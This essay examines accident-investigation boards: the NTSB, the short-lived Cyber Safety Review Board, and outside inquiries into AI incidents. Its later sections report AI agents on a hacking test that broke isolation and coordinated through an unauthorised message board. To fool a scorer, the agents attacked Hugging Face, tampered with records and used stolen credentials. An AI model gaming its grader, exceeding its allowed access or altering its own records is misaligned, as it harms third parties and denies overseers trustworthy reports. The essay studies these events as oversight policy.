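Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code bars any part of a board report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident it describes. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a federal judge in Washington state enforcing this rule by striking out both a report and the parts of an expert's statement that depended on it.

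The bar on using a board's accident report in court is narrow. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines the barred "Board accident report" as the one that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. The investigators' factual reports are separate, and lawyers for victims' families can and do use them. The bar also applies only to damages suits, so it does not stop a prosecutor from using the board's report. It mainly keeps the board's conclusions from becoming central evidence in crash lawsuits, which would give the parties a strong reason to fight over each sentence. It does much less to protect a mechanic or controller who is deciding whether to be frank, since the interview may well appear in the public docket under the witness's name.

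### The method applied to software

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Investigators had little wreckage to examine, and most of the important evidence was in the car's data, which Uber supplied as a party to the investigation.

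The NTSB's report of November 2019 reconstructs the last few seconds from that data. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms.

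Investigators then asked why nothing else had stopped the car. The car was a Volvo with built-in automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators looking away from the road.

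The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for lax oversight of testing. Putting the operator first is debatable, since the report describes a company that had removed every other safeguard and then relied on one bored person. Having to name a probable cause tends to produce this kind of ranking, and newspapers seldom report the factors below the first.

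Still, the board addressed more than the criminal case did. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The board's six recommendations were about the wider system she worked in. It asked the federal road safety regulator to make developers submit safety assessments of their automated cars, which was then voluntary, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require a safety plan before anyone tested such cars on its roads. In 2021 the federal regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it receives those reports only after the crashes that safety assessments are meant to prevent.

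The board has since investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which drivers were using Ford's BlueCruise, a system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In January 2026 it opened an inquiry into driverless cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, that had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The board chooses which highway cases to investigate, so it can take up a pattern of near misses without waiting for an injury if it thinks the lesson is worth the staff time.

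### Where the model is weak

The party system depends on companies handing over what they know, including things investigators have not thought to ask for. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 operating as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited. Boeing had studied overheating of that tank in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but it did not give the study to the board until 1999. A subpoena would not have helped much, because nobody at the board knew the study existed.

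At about the same time, the research organisation RAND reviewed the board's methods at the board's request. RAND concluded that the threat of large lawsuits gave parties a conflict of interest that could undermine the most important investigations. It advised the board to relieve its overworked staff and bring in more experts with no stake in the result, for example from universities and government laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the system. Using more outside experts seems right, but it only works in fields that have a fair number of them.

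The board has also become much less independent of the President. The President nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Under section 1111(c), a President may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in a short email that gave no reason. In February 2026 the Senate voted 50–45 to fill his seat with John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive. *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a party-line vote. In March the White House removed Inman, the Republican who had spoken for the board after the Washington crash. This time it gave reasons, including a failure to attend at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the removal "a political hit job" (Fortune,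 2026).

Brown sued, and his lawyers' brief, published by Democracy Forward (2025), relied on a 1935 Supreme Court precedent that let Congress protect members of expert agencies that lacked substantial executive power from being fired without cause. They had a fair argument that the NTSB was such an agency. In a 1999 opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, Chief Judge Edwards had written that the board "does not function as a traditional regulatory or adjudicatory body".

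The Supreme Court then overruled the precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counted making binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power, but declined to define that power's outer limits. The NTSB makes no transport safety rules, but it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against the loss of their licences. On 31 October a federal trial judge dismissed Brown's case, holding that NTSB members wield executive power and that Congress therefore cannot shield them from removal (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*). A higher court could still disagree. For now, members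 who vote to blame a federal agency know that the President can dismiss them without giving a reason.

Vacancies are a more mundane problem. In late August 2026, just over three months after the Senate confirmed him for a new term, Vice Chairman Michael Graham announced that he would retire on 2 October. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, pointed out that this would leave three members unless someone joined first. Three is the legal minimum for the board to do business, so one more resignation or dismissal would then stop it from voting on the cause of any accident. DeLeeuw's term ends on 31 December, although the law lets members stay until a successor arrives.

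Other countries have trouble finishing investigations. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that built, registered or operated the aircraft may send representatives. The inquiry is purely a safety investigation, with a preliminary report due in about 30 days and a final one, in general, within a year. Yet only about half of these investigations lead to a published final report, according to an airline industry official in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). China has yet to publish one on the loss of a China Eastern airliner in 2022. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that countries usually blame a shortage of qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone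 crashed the aircraft deliberately. Annex 13 has been in place since 1951 and almost every government supports it, so shared rules evidently do not guarantee that countries will publish their findings.

### Two other designs

The Dutch Safety Board, which began work in 2005, has a far wider remit, covering transport, industry, health care, defence and most other areas of public safety. It has to investigate certain accidents, but otherwise it chooses its subjects. It has used that freedom to investigate computing incidents, including the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. In 2021 it reported on security flaws in Citrix software that many Dutch organisations used for remote access. A general board like this can investigate a new kind of accident without a new law. But it cannot keep deep expertise in every field,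 and in most fields it will see too few cases to build a record like the NTSB's in aviation.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body covers a narrower field and protects witnesses much more strongly. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, what patients, families and staff tell its investigators is confidential, and disclosing it is a crime, with a few exceptions. Even a coroner needs a High Court order to obtain it. A nurse can therefore admit a mistake with far more confidence than a controller whose interview may go into the NTSB's docket. But the confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the investigators' conclusions against the evidence, as anyone can with the Washington crash. The body may also lose its separate existence, because in 2025 the government accepted a proposal to move it into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can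 prosecute them.

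## What happened when cybersecurity copied the accident board?

In May 2021 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board modelled on the NTSB. The board finished three reviews, the last of which harshly criticised Microsoft. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, and nobody has replaced them.

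Some specialists had doubted from the start that the aviation model would work for cybersecurity. R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* quotes Tatyana Bolton, a former official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who thought that "the timelines alone" made a cyber NTSB almost impossible. She wanted the government to decide first who does what during an attack.

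### A committee of people with other jobs

The NTSB is a separate agency with its own statute and full-time investigators. The cyber board was a committee inside DHS, and DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) limited it to "an advisory capacity only". ITPro's *DHS establishes the nation’s first Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that it had 15 founding members from government and the security industry. The chair, Robert Silvers, was also the department's under secretary for policy, and the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a vice president at Google.

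CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes how the board worked. CISA's director appointed the standing members. Members from companies served in a personal capacity, under federal ethics rules, and needed a security clearance. The board could not choose its own cases. An incident serious enough to need a special federal coordination group would trigger a review, and otherwise only the President, the Secretary of Homeland Security or CISA's director could assign one. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on what companies and agencies agreed to tell it.

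### Log4j and Lapsus$

The Cyber Safety Review Board began its first review in February 2022. The subject was Log4j, free software that other programs use to record their activity. Developers had built it into millions of systems, and in December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take over many of the machines running it. The board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals and published its report in July 2022.

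The board concluded that attackers had used the flaw less than experts had feared, but that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years and perhaps decades, Cybersecurity Dive reported. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours dealing with the problem. There is little evidence that the board's review changed much. In December 2023 the internet company Cloudflare still found Log4j among attackers' top targets. CISA presented this as proof that the board had been right. The board was right, but its advice had evidently not removed the danger.

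The second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large organisations and demanded money. The board worked from December 2022 to August 2023, again through voluntary interviews. The two reviews together drew on people from about 100 organisations. The board found that Lapsus$ relied less on sophisticated tools than on well-known weaknesses, such as login codes sent by text message. In a "SIM swap", for example, a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone, which then receives the codes.

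This time one result is easy to trace. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swaps, and its chairwoman said it was following the board's recommendation. The board could not order phone companies to do anything, but the commission had the necessary power and was willing to use it.

### The Microsoft review

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the break-in to a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to prove that a user had logged in. Anyone who had the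 key could forge that proof.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after that process led to a major outage. It had no system for alerting staff that an old key was still active.

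The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written their own alert, named "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

The board interviewed 20 organisations. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers, and the board thanked it for its "full cooperation". The State Department, the Commerce Department and the FBI also supplied evidence. The board asked other large cloud companies how they protected their keys, and learned that these companies had controls Microsoft lacked. That comparison, which did not depend on Microsoft, was probably the most damaging evidence in the review.

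The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a reform plan with deadlines, and consider putting security work ahead of new features until security improved.

The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In a blog post of 6 September 2023, Microsoft had said that the hackers most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, and that it had realised this soon after publication because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. Without an outside inquiry, customers might have believed the first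 explanation for much longer.

So a board without subpoena power can produce blunt findings. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who had long argued for a cyber NTSB, called the review a "well-earned rebuke" in *CSRB Report on Microsoft* on Shostack + Friends Blog, and thought the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. But the conditions were unusually good. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, two of the victims were federal departments with their own records, and refusing to cooperate would have been embarrassing. A company that had fewer government customers, and whose victims had seen less, could have refused with few consequences.

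The board never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider, and had not found the answer. If Microsoft really did not know, a subpoena would not have revealed how the hackers got the key. It might have let the board check whether Microsoft knew, but only if the board had enough technical staff to search what it received. Without a subpoena, the board could say only that it believed Microsoft had answered its questions as well as the company could.

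Microsoft launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, during the review, and expanded it after the report came out. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with significant effort to improve, but he had sat on the board and was not a neutral judge of the board's effect. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had cited.

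### Salt Typhoon and the empty board

The board's fourth review covered Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign that had broken into American telephone networks. DHS dismissed the members partway through the review, describing this as an effort to cut costs (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). The saving probably wasn't large, because the members had other jobs. In May 2025 four Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the department that the review had effectively ended on 20 January and asked it to re-establish the board. DHS has not announced any new members.

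Nobody has finished the Salt Typhoon review. In September 2026 Warner and the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would jointly write voluntary security practices for telephone companies (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). If it passes, they will have to write those practices without the independent account of causes that the board was preparing.

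In November 2026 several large systems failed within six days. Microsoft's email had problems for most of a day, the FAA stopped departures across the country, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. Officials did not link any of these failures to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure, and the FAA is investigating alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspect sites. No federal agency has published a study that examines the failures together.

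Rosenzweig (2026) argued in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the old board, though imperfect, could have tested the companies' explanations and the growing suspicion that a rush to patch flaws found by AI caused the outages. Perhaps it could have, but Hanson points out that none of its three completed reviews concerned an accident. The rules would have allowed such a review, because the federal definition of a significant cyber incident depends on harm and does not require an attacker, but someone in government would still have had to request it.

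### Three complaints about the board

Republicans in Congress complained about conflicts of interest on the board. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told DHS in 2025 that there was "no accountability mechanism" to prevent them, and asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it. The board did have this problem, since Google competes with Microsoft for cloud customers, supplied evidence to the Microsoft review, and employed the board's first deputy chair.

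Garbarino overstated his case, though. Members had to disclose their finances, and DHS's career ethics lawyers reviewed every decision about who could take part. Four members had to sit out the Microsoft review, leaving twelve. The Washington Times (2024) noted that security specialists move between government and industry, and that the leading firms have government clients. Better rules would not change this, and a board that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of its expertise. Still, the board never had to judge a company that employed one of its members, so its toughness towards Microsoft does not show that it could judge such a company impartially.

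Others objected to the choice of cases. The executive order had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign discovered in 2020 that had reached several federal agencies, including DHS. The White House and DHS gave it Log4j instead. CISA says that Log4j was more urgent, and that the department considers whether others have already studied an incident at length. Both points are fair, but the change also meant that a DHS committee did not have to review a failure at DHS. Congress had made the NTSB independent so that its investigators would not have to review their own department.

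The board also had no statute establishing it. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported giving it subpoena power because companies may have a profit motive to withhold information. John Miller, who represented a technology trade association, opposed the idea. Opponents worry that compulsion would make companies less candid.

In his written testimony, Herr (2024) was patient about the board's shortcomings. He described it as a first version and noted that the government created its first body to investigate air accidents in the 1920s, but the NTSB did not take its present form until the 1970s. The board had also answered Bolton's doubt about timing by completing its reviews in five to eight months, much less time than the NTSB usually needs for a major report. It was quick partly because it mostly examined other people's investigations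 and did little forensic work itself.

### Plans for a board with a statute

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have written the board into law, given it permanent staff and let it open a case by a two-thirds vote of its own members. It would also have barred the use of the board's reports in damages suits, much as the law does for the NTSB's reports.

The draft, which Congress did not pass, addressed the objection to subpoenas by limiting their use and giving companies a reason to cooperate without one. The board would first have to ask for information, and could issue a subpoena only if the response was deficient and two-thirds of the federal members voting agreed. Members from industry could not vote, so they could not help subpoena a competitor. If a company answered the first request, regulators could not base an enforcement action solely on what it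 had provided, and its submission would be largely unusable in court. Information obtained by subpoena would not have those protections.

Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would create a successor board that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the first in September. His bill would have the President appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. They would have subpoena power and technical staff, and could examine near misses and gaps in federal regulation, but could not assign legal fault (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

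Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not clearly either, so the July attack might fall outside that part of the board's remit. The board would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which includes Hugging Face, so it could perhaps examine the attack on those grounds.

The other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, has support from both parties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced it on 17 November. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. That may be easier to pass than a new agency, but the board would again be in an awkward position whenever CISA's own conduct was in question. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does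 not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Silvers said many in the field were hoping for action in the next Congress.

### What the executive order could and could not do

The order produced a working board quickly. DHS seated the members nine months after Biden signed it, and they delivered their first report five months later. Congress might have argued for years over the membership and powers of a statutory board, as it had over the NTSB's. By then, reviews of Log4j and Microsoft would have been mainly of historical interest.

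But the next administration could undo the arrangement just as quickly. DHS only had to dismiss the board's members and not replace them. It did not need to persuade Congress or even abolish the board.

A statute might not have saved the jobs of the Cyber Safety Review Board's members, since there have been dismissals at the NTSB too. But the NTSB still has its staff, its budget and a legal duty to investigate, which a President cannot cancel by dismissing people. It finished its investigation of the Washington air collision, which happened nine days after the Salt Typhoon review stopped.

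DHS published its draft bill to make the board permanent in April 2023, almost two years after the executive order and before the board had finished its second review. The board's Microsoft report, its strongest argument for permanence, came out a year later, nine months before the administration changed. Anyone who creates an AI board by executive order would do well to send Congress a bill at the same time.

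## What can outside investigators learn when a company invites them in?

No accident board was responsible for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. On 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting that its agents were responsible, it reached an agreement with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, began work at OpenAI's premises that evening. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its report.

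### The terms

OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the terms of their work, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe them in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

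The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed the day before for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a good question, even though a company under investigation has an interest in showing that somebody else's test was partly to blame. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the way the task requires, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

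METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, and spent about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but the investigators could tell readers whether a redaction had removed something important. They marked a few such places. For example, OpenAI cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

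OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, covering every agent that a simple text search could link to the agents' main message board. In total, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

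With both the messages and the transcripts, the investigators could test whether OpenAI had left much out. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. Any outsider who worries about hand-picked evidence could copy this check. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and the investigators had to take its word that it had not edited the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

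### What three people found in six days

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the shared software service that supplied them with code. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the unreleased prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

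The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One became a coordinator and sent the others hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to run experiments that would teach the group something but would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing the test. Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results alone.

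The investigators also explained why the agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer when they could already produce the answers. The agents had worked out the answers within hours of setting up the message board, but held back because they had read the test's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked, but OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

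OpenAI's July account was that the agents were trying to get the solutions. An engineer who believed it would lock up the answers, which would have done little good here. The later account suggests that developers should worry about impossible tasks, and about how far an agent will go to satisfy a grader it has only imagined. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion without outside investigators, since its own inquiry was still under way and its understanding was changing.

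The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that decided its instructions were meant to include hacking Hugging Face. Even so, of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. In another case, the agents did not email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset because they had ethical objections.

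Agents had also tampered with some of the records that the investigators were reading. The changes the investigators found were small, easily spotted experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the changes were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes. Unlike accident investigators reading a flight recorder, future investigators of AI incidents will have to consider that an agent may have altered its own records.

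### What they could not examine

The investigators never had access to the prototype model behind most of the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the prototype had written, but they could not run it again, for instance on tasks that were possible to complete, to see whether it still cheated. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but it also put the most important evidence out of reach. The NTSB, by contrast, has a legal right to test any part of a crashed aircraft.

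The investigators could not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Several people at OpenAI told them that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. The investigators recorded these remarks but could not follow them up.

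Such limits can change what an investigation finds. If the FAA had been able to restrict the NTSB to events on the night of the Washington collision, the report would have covered a busy controller and a helicopter crew, but not where the FAA had put the helicopter route.

The agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the end date also put that episode outside the investigation's scope. The episode affects how reliable the evidence is, because OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, when the agents already had enough control over the system holding it to change or delete entries. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board in any way that mattered. OpenAI also excluded its safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned remedies, so the investigators could not say whether the company had fixed the problem.

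A more awkward weakness of their method was that they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did this because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and three people could not get through them in six days. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and in another case it invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent had used stolen credentials and disguised what it was doing, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious.

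Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate lie, but they were "not confident" they would have noticed one. They also point out, correctly, that nobody could have done the work without AI in the time available, but OpenAI set that time limit. With a few months and a larger team, they could have read far more themselves or compared Sol's conclusions with those of unrelated models.

Some of their figures are therefore more reliable than others. The count of about 1,200 communicating agents is based largely on a plain text search. The figures on motive are based on Sol's reading of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators had no time to check those classifications carefully. The general finding is still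 credible because the agents discussed the scorer constantly in passages the investigators read themselves.

### Was it independent?

Some readers refused to call the investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions with METR, supplied the computing power and kept the right to cut the text, and it could decline to invite METR again. A few critics thought the investigators should have publicly rejected these terms instead of putting their names to the result.

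METR's investigators acknowledged in a footnote that they depend on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware their conduct might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They still stood by their substantive claims and called the investigation an excellent precedent.

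They were honest to say so, and the admission should change how people read the report. Nothing in it suggests that they misstated a fact, but a reader cannot tell which findings they softened, or which they would have put first if they did not need to work with OpenAI again.

METR's argument for accepting the terms is strong in the short run. METR had no subpoena power, so the alternative was probably no outside account. OpenAI also gave more access as the work went on, allowing two extra visits and sharing about four times as many transcripts. But the same argument would justify almost any terms, because there will always be another incident to preserve access for.

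Money is a smaller worry than METR's dependence on AI companies for access, which it cannot get elsewhere. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so $400,000 of credits that it could spend only on the investigation gave it little financial reason to soften its findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on trial risk assessments, and companies have given it access and free tokens for its wider research.

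The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates, but it can remove a company from an investigation for breaking the rules, whereas at OpenAI the investigators could be removed. METR has been careful about such distinctions before. Its earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, disclaims any intention to present its work as auditing or as meaningful oversight.

### METR at Anthropic

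Working with METR helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, before METR had published anything about the company's incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, posted on 30 July, described Claude's attacks on three outside organisations. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

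Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's next search, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, up from about 141,000 in the first. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident eventually, but it did so in August because outsiders had asked for the evidence and it had to prepare the files for them. As at OpenAI, though, the company's own model did much of the searching.

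Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR by 9 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. This goes well beyond what OpenAI offered in August. An investigator with an employee's access can look for things nobody thought to put in a dataset, and can keep investigating after getting the first answers.

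METR's list of publications in late November included no report on the four incidents. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the list also left out the Hugging Face report. Since the agreement, METR has published other work on Anthropic, including a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and two reviews of the August risk report, Anthropic's own assessment of the dangers its models pose.

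The first of the two reviews came out on 20 October under the older, more restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

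For the second review, METR had much deeper access, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It added that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

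Investigators whom a company invites in may see evidence that they cannot publish. METR's companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the conclusion without the evidence. His comparison of the public and private versions shows what METR learned from its access. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

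The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was therefore published in full, while the review with better terms was published with much of its supporting evidence removed. The more an investigator sees, the more the company will want to keep secret, so deeper access may give the public firmer conclusions but less ability to check them.

Writing in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) objected to that bargain in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Anthropic answers that some information would help malicious actors or commercial rivals, so a trusted outsider should see it and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's approach may be good enough for deciding whether one company's models are safe this month. But Cotra is surely right about the slower job of writing standards for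 other developers, because their engineers need to know what went wrong and how the investigators know.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

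The three replied on 8 October with an open letter denying the accusation. TechCrunch, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), reported that they had addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in third-party safety monitors.

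*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no more detail. According to the letter, Balesni had instead been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

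OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say specifically what Korbak had told METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, says the dismissed staff had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

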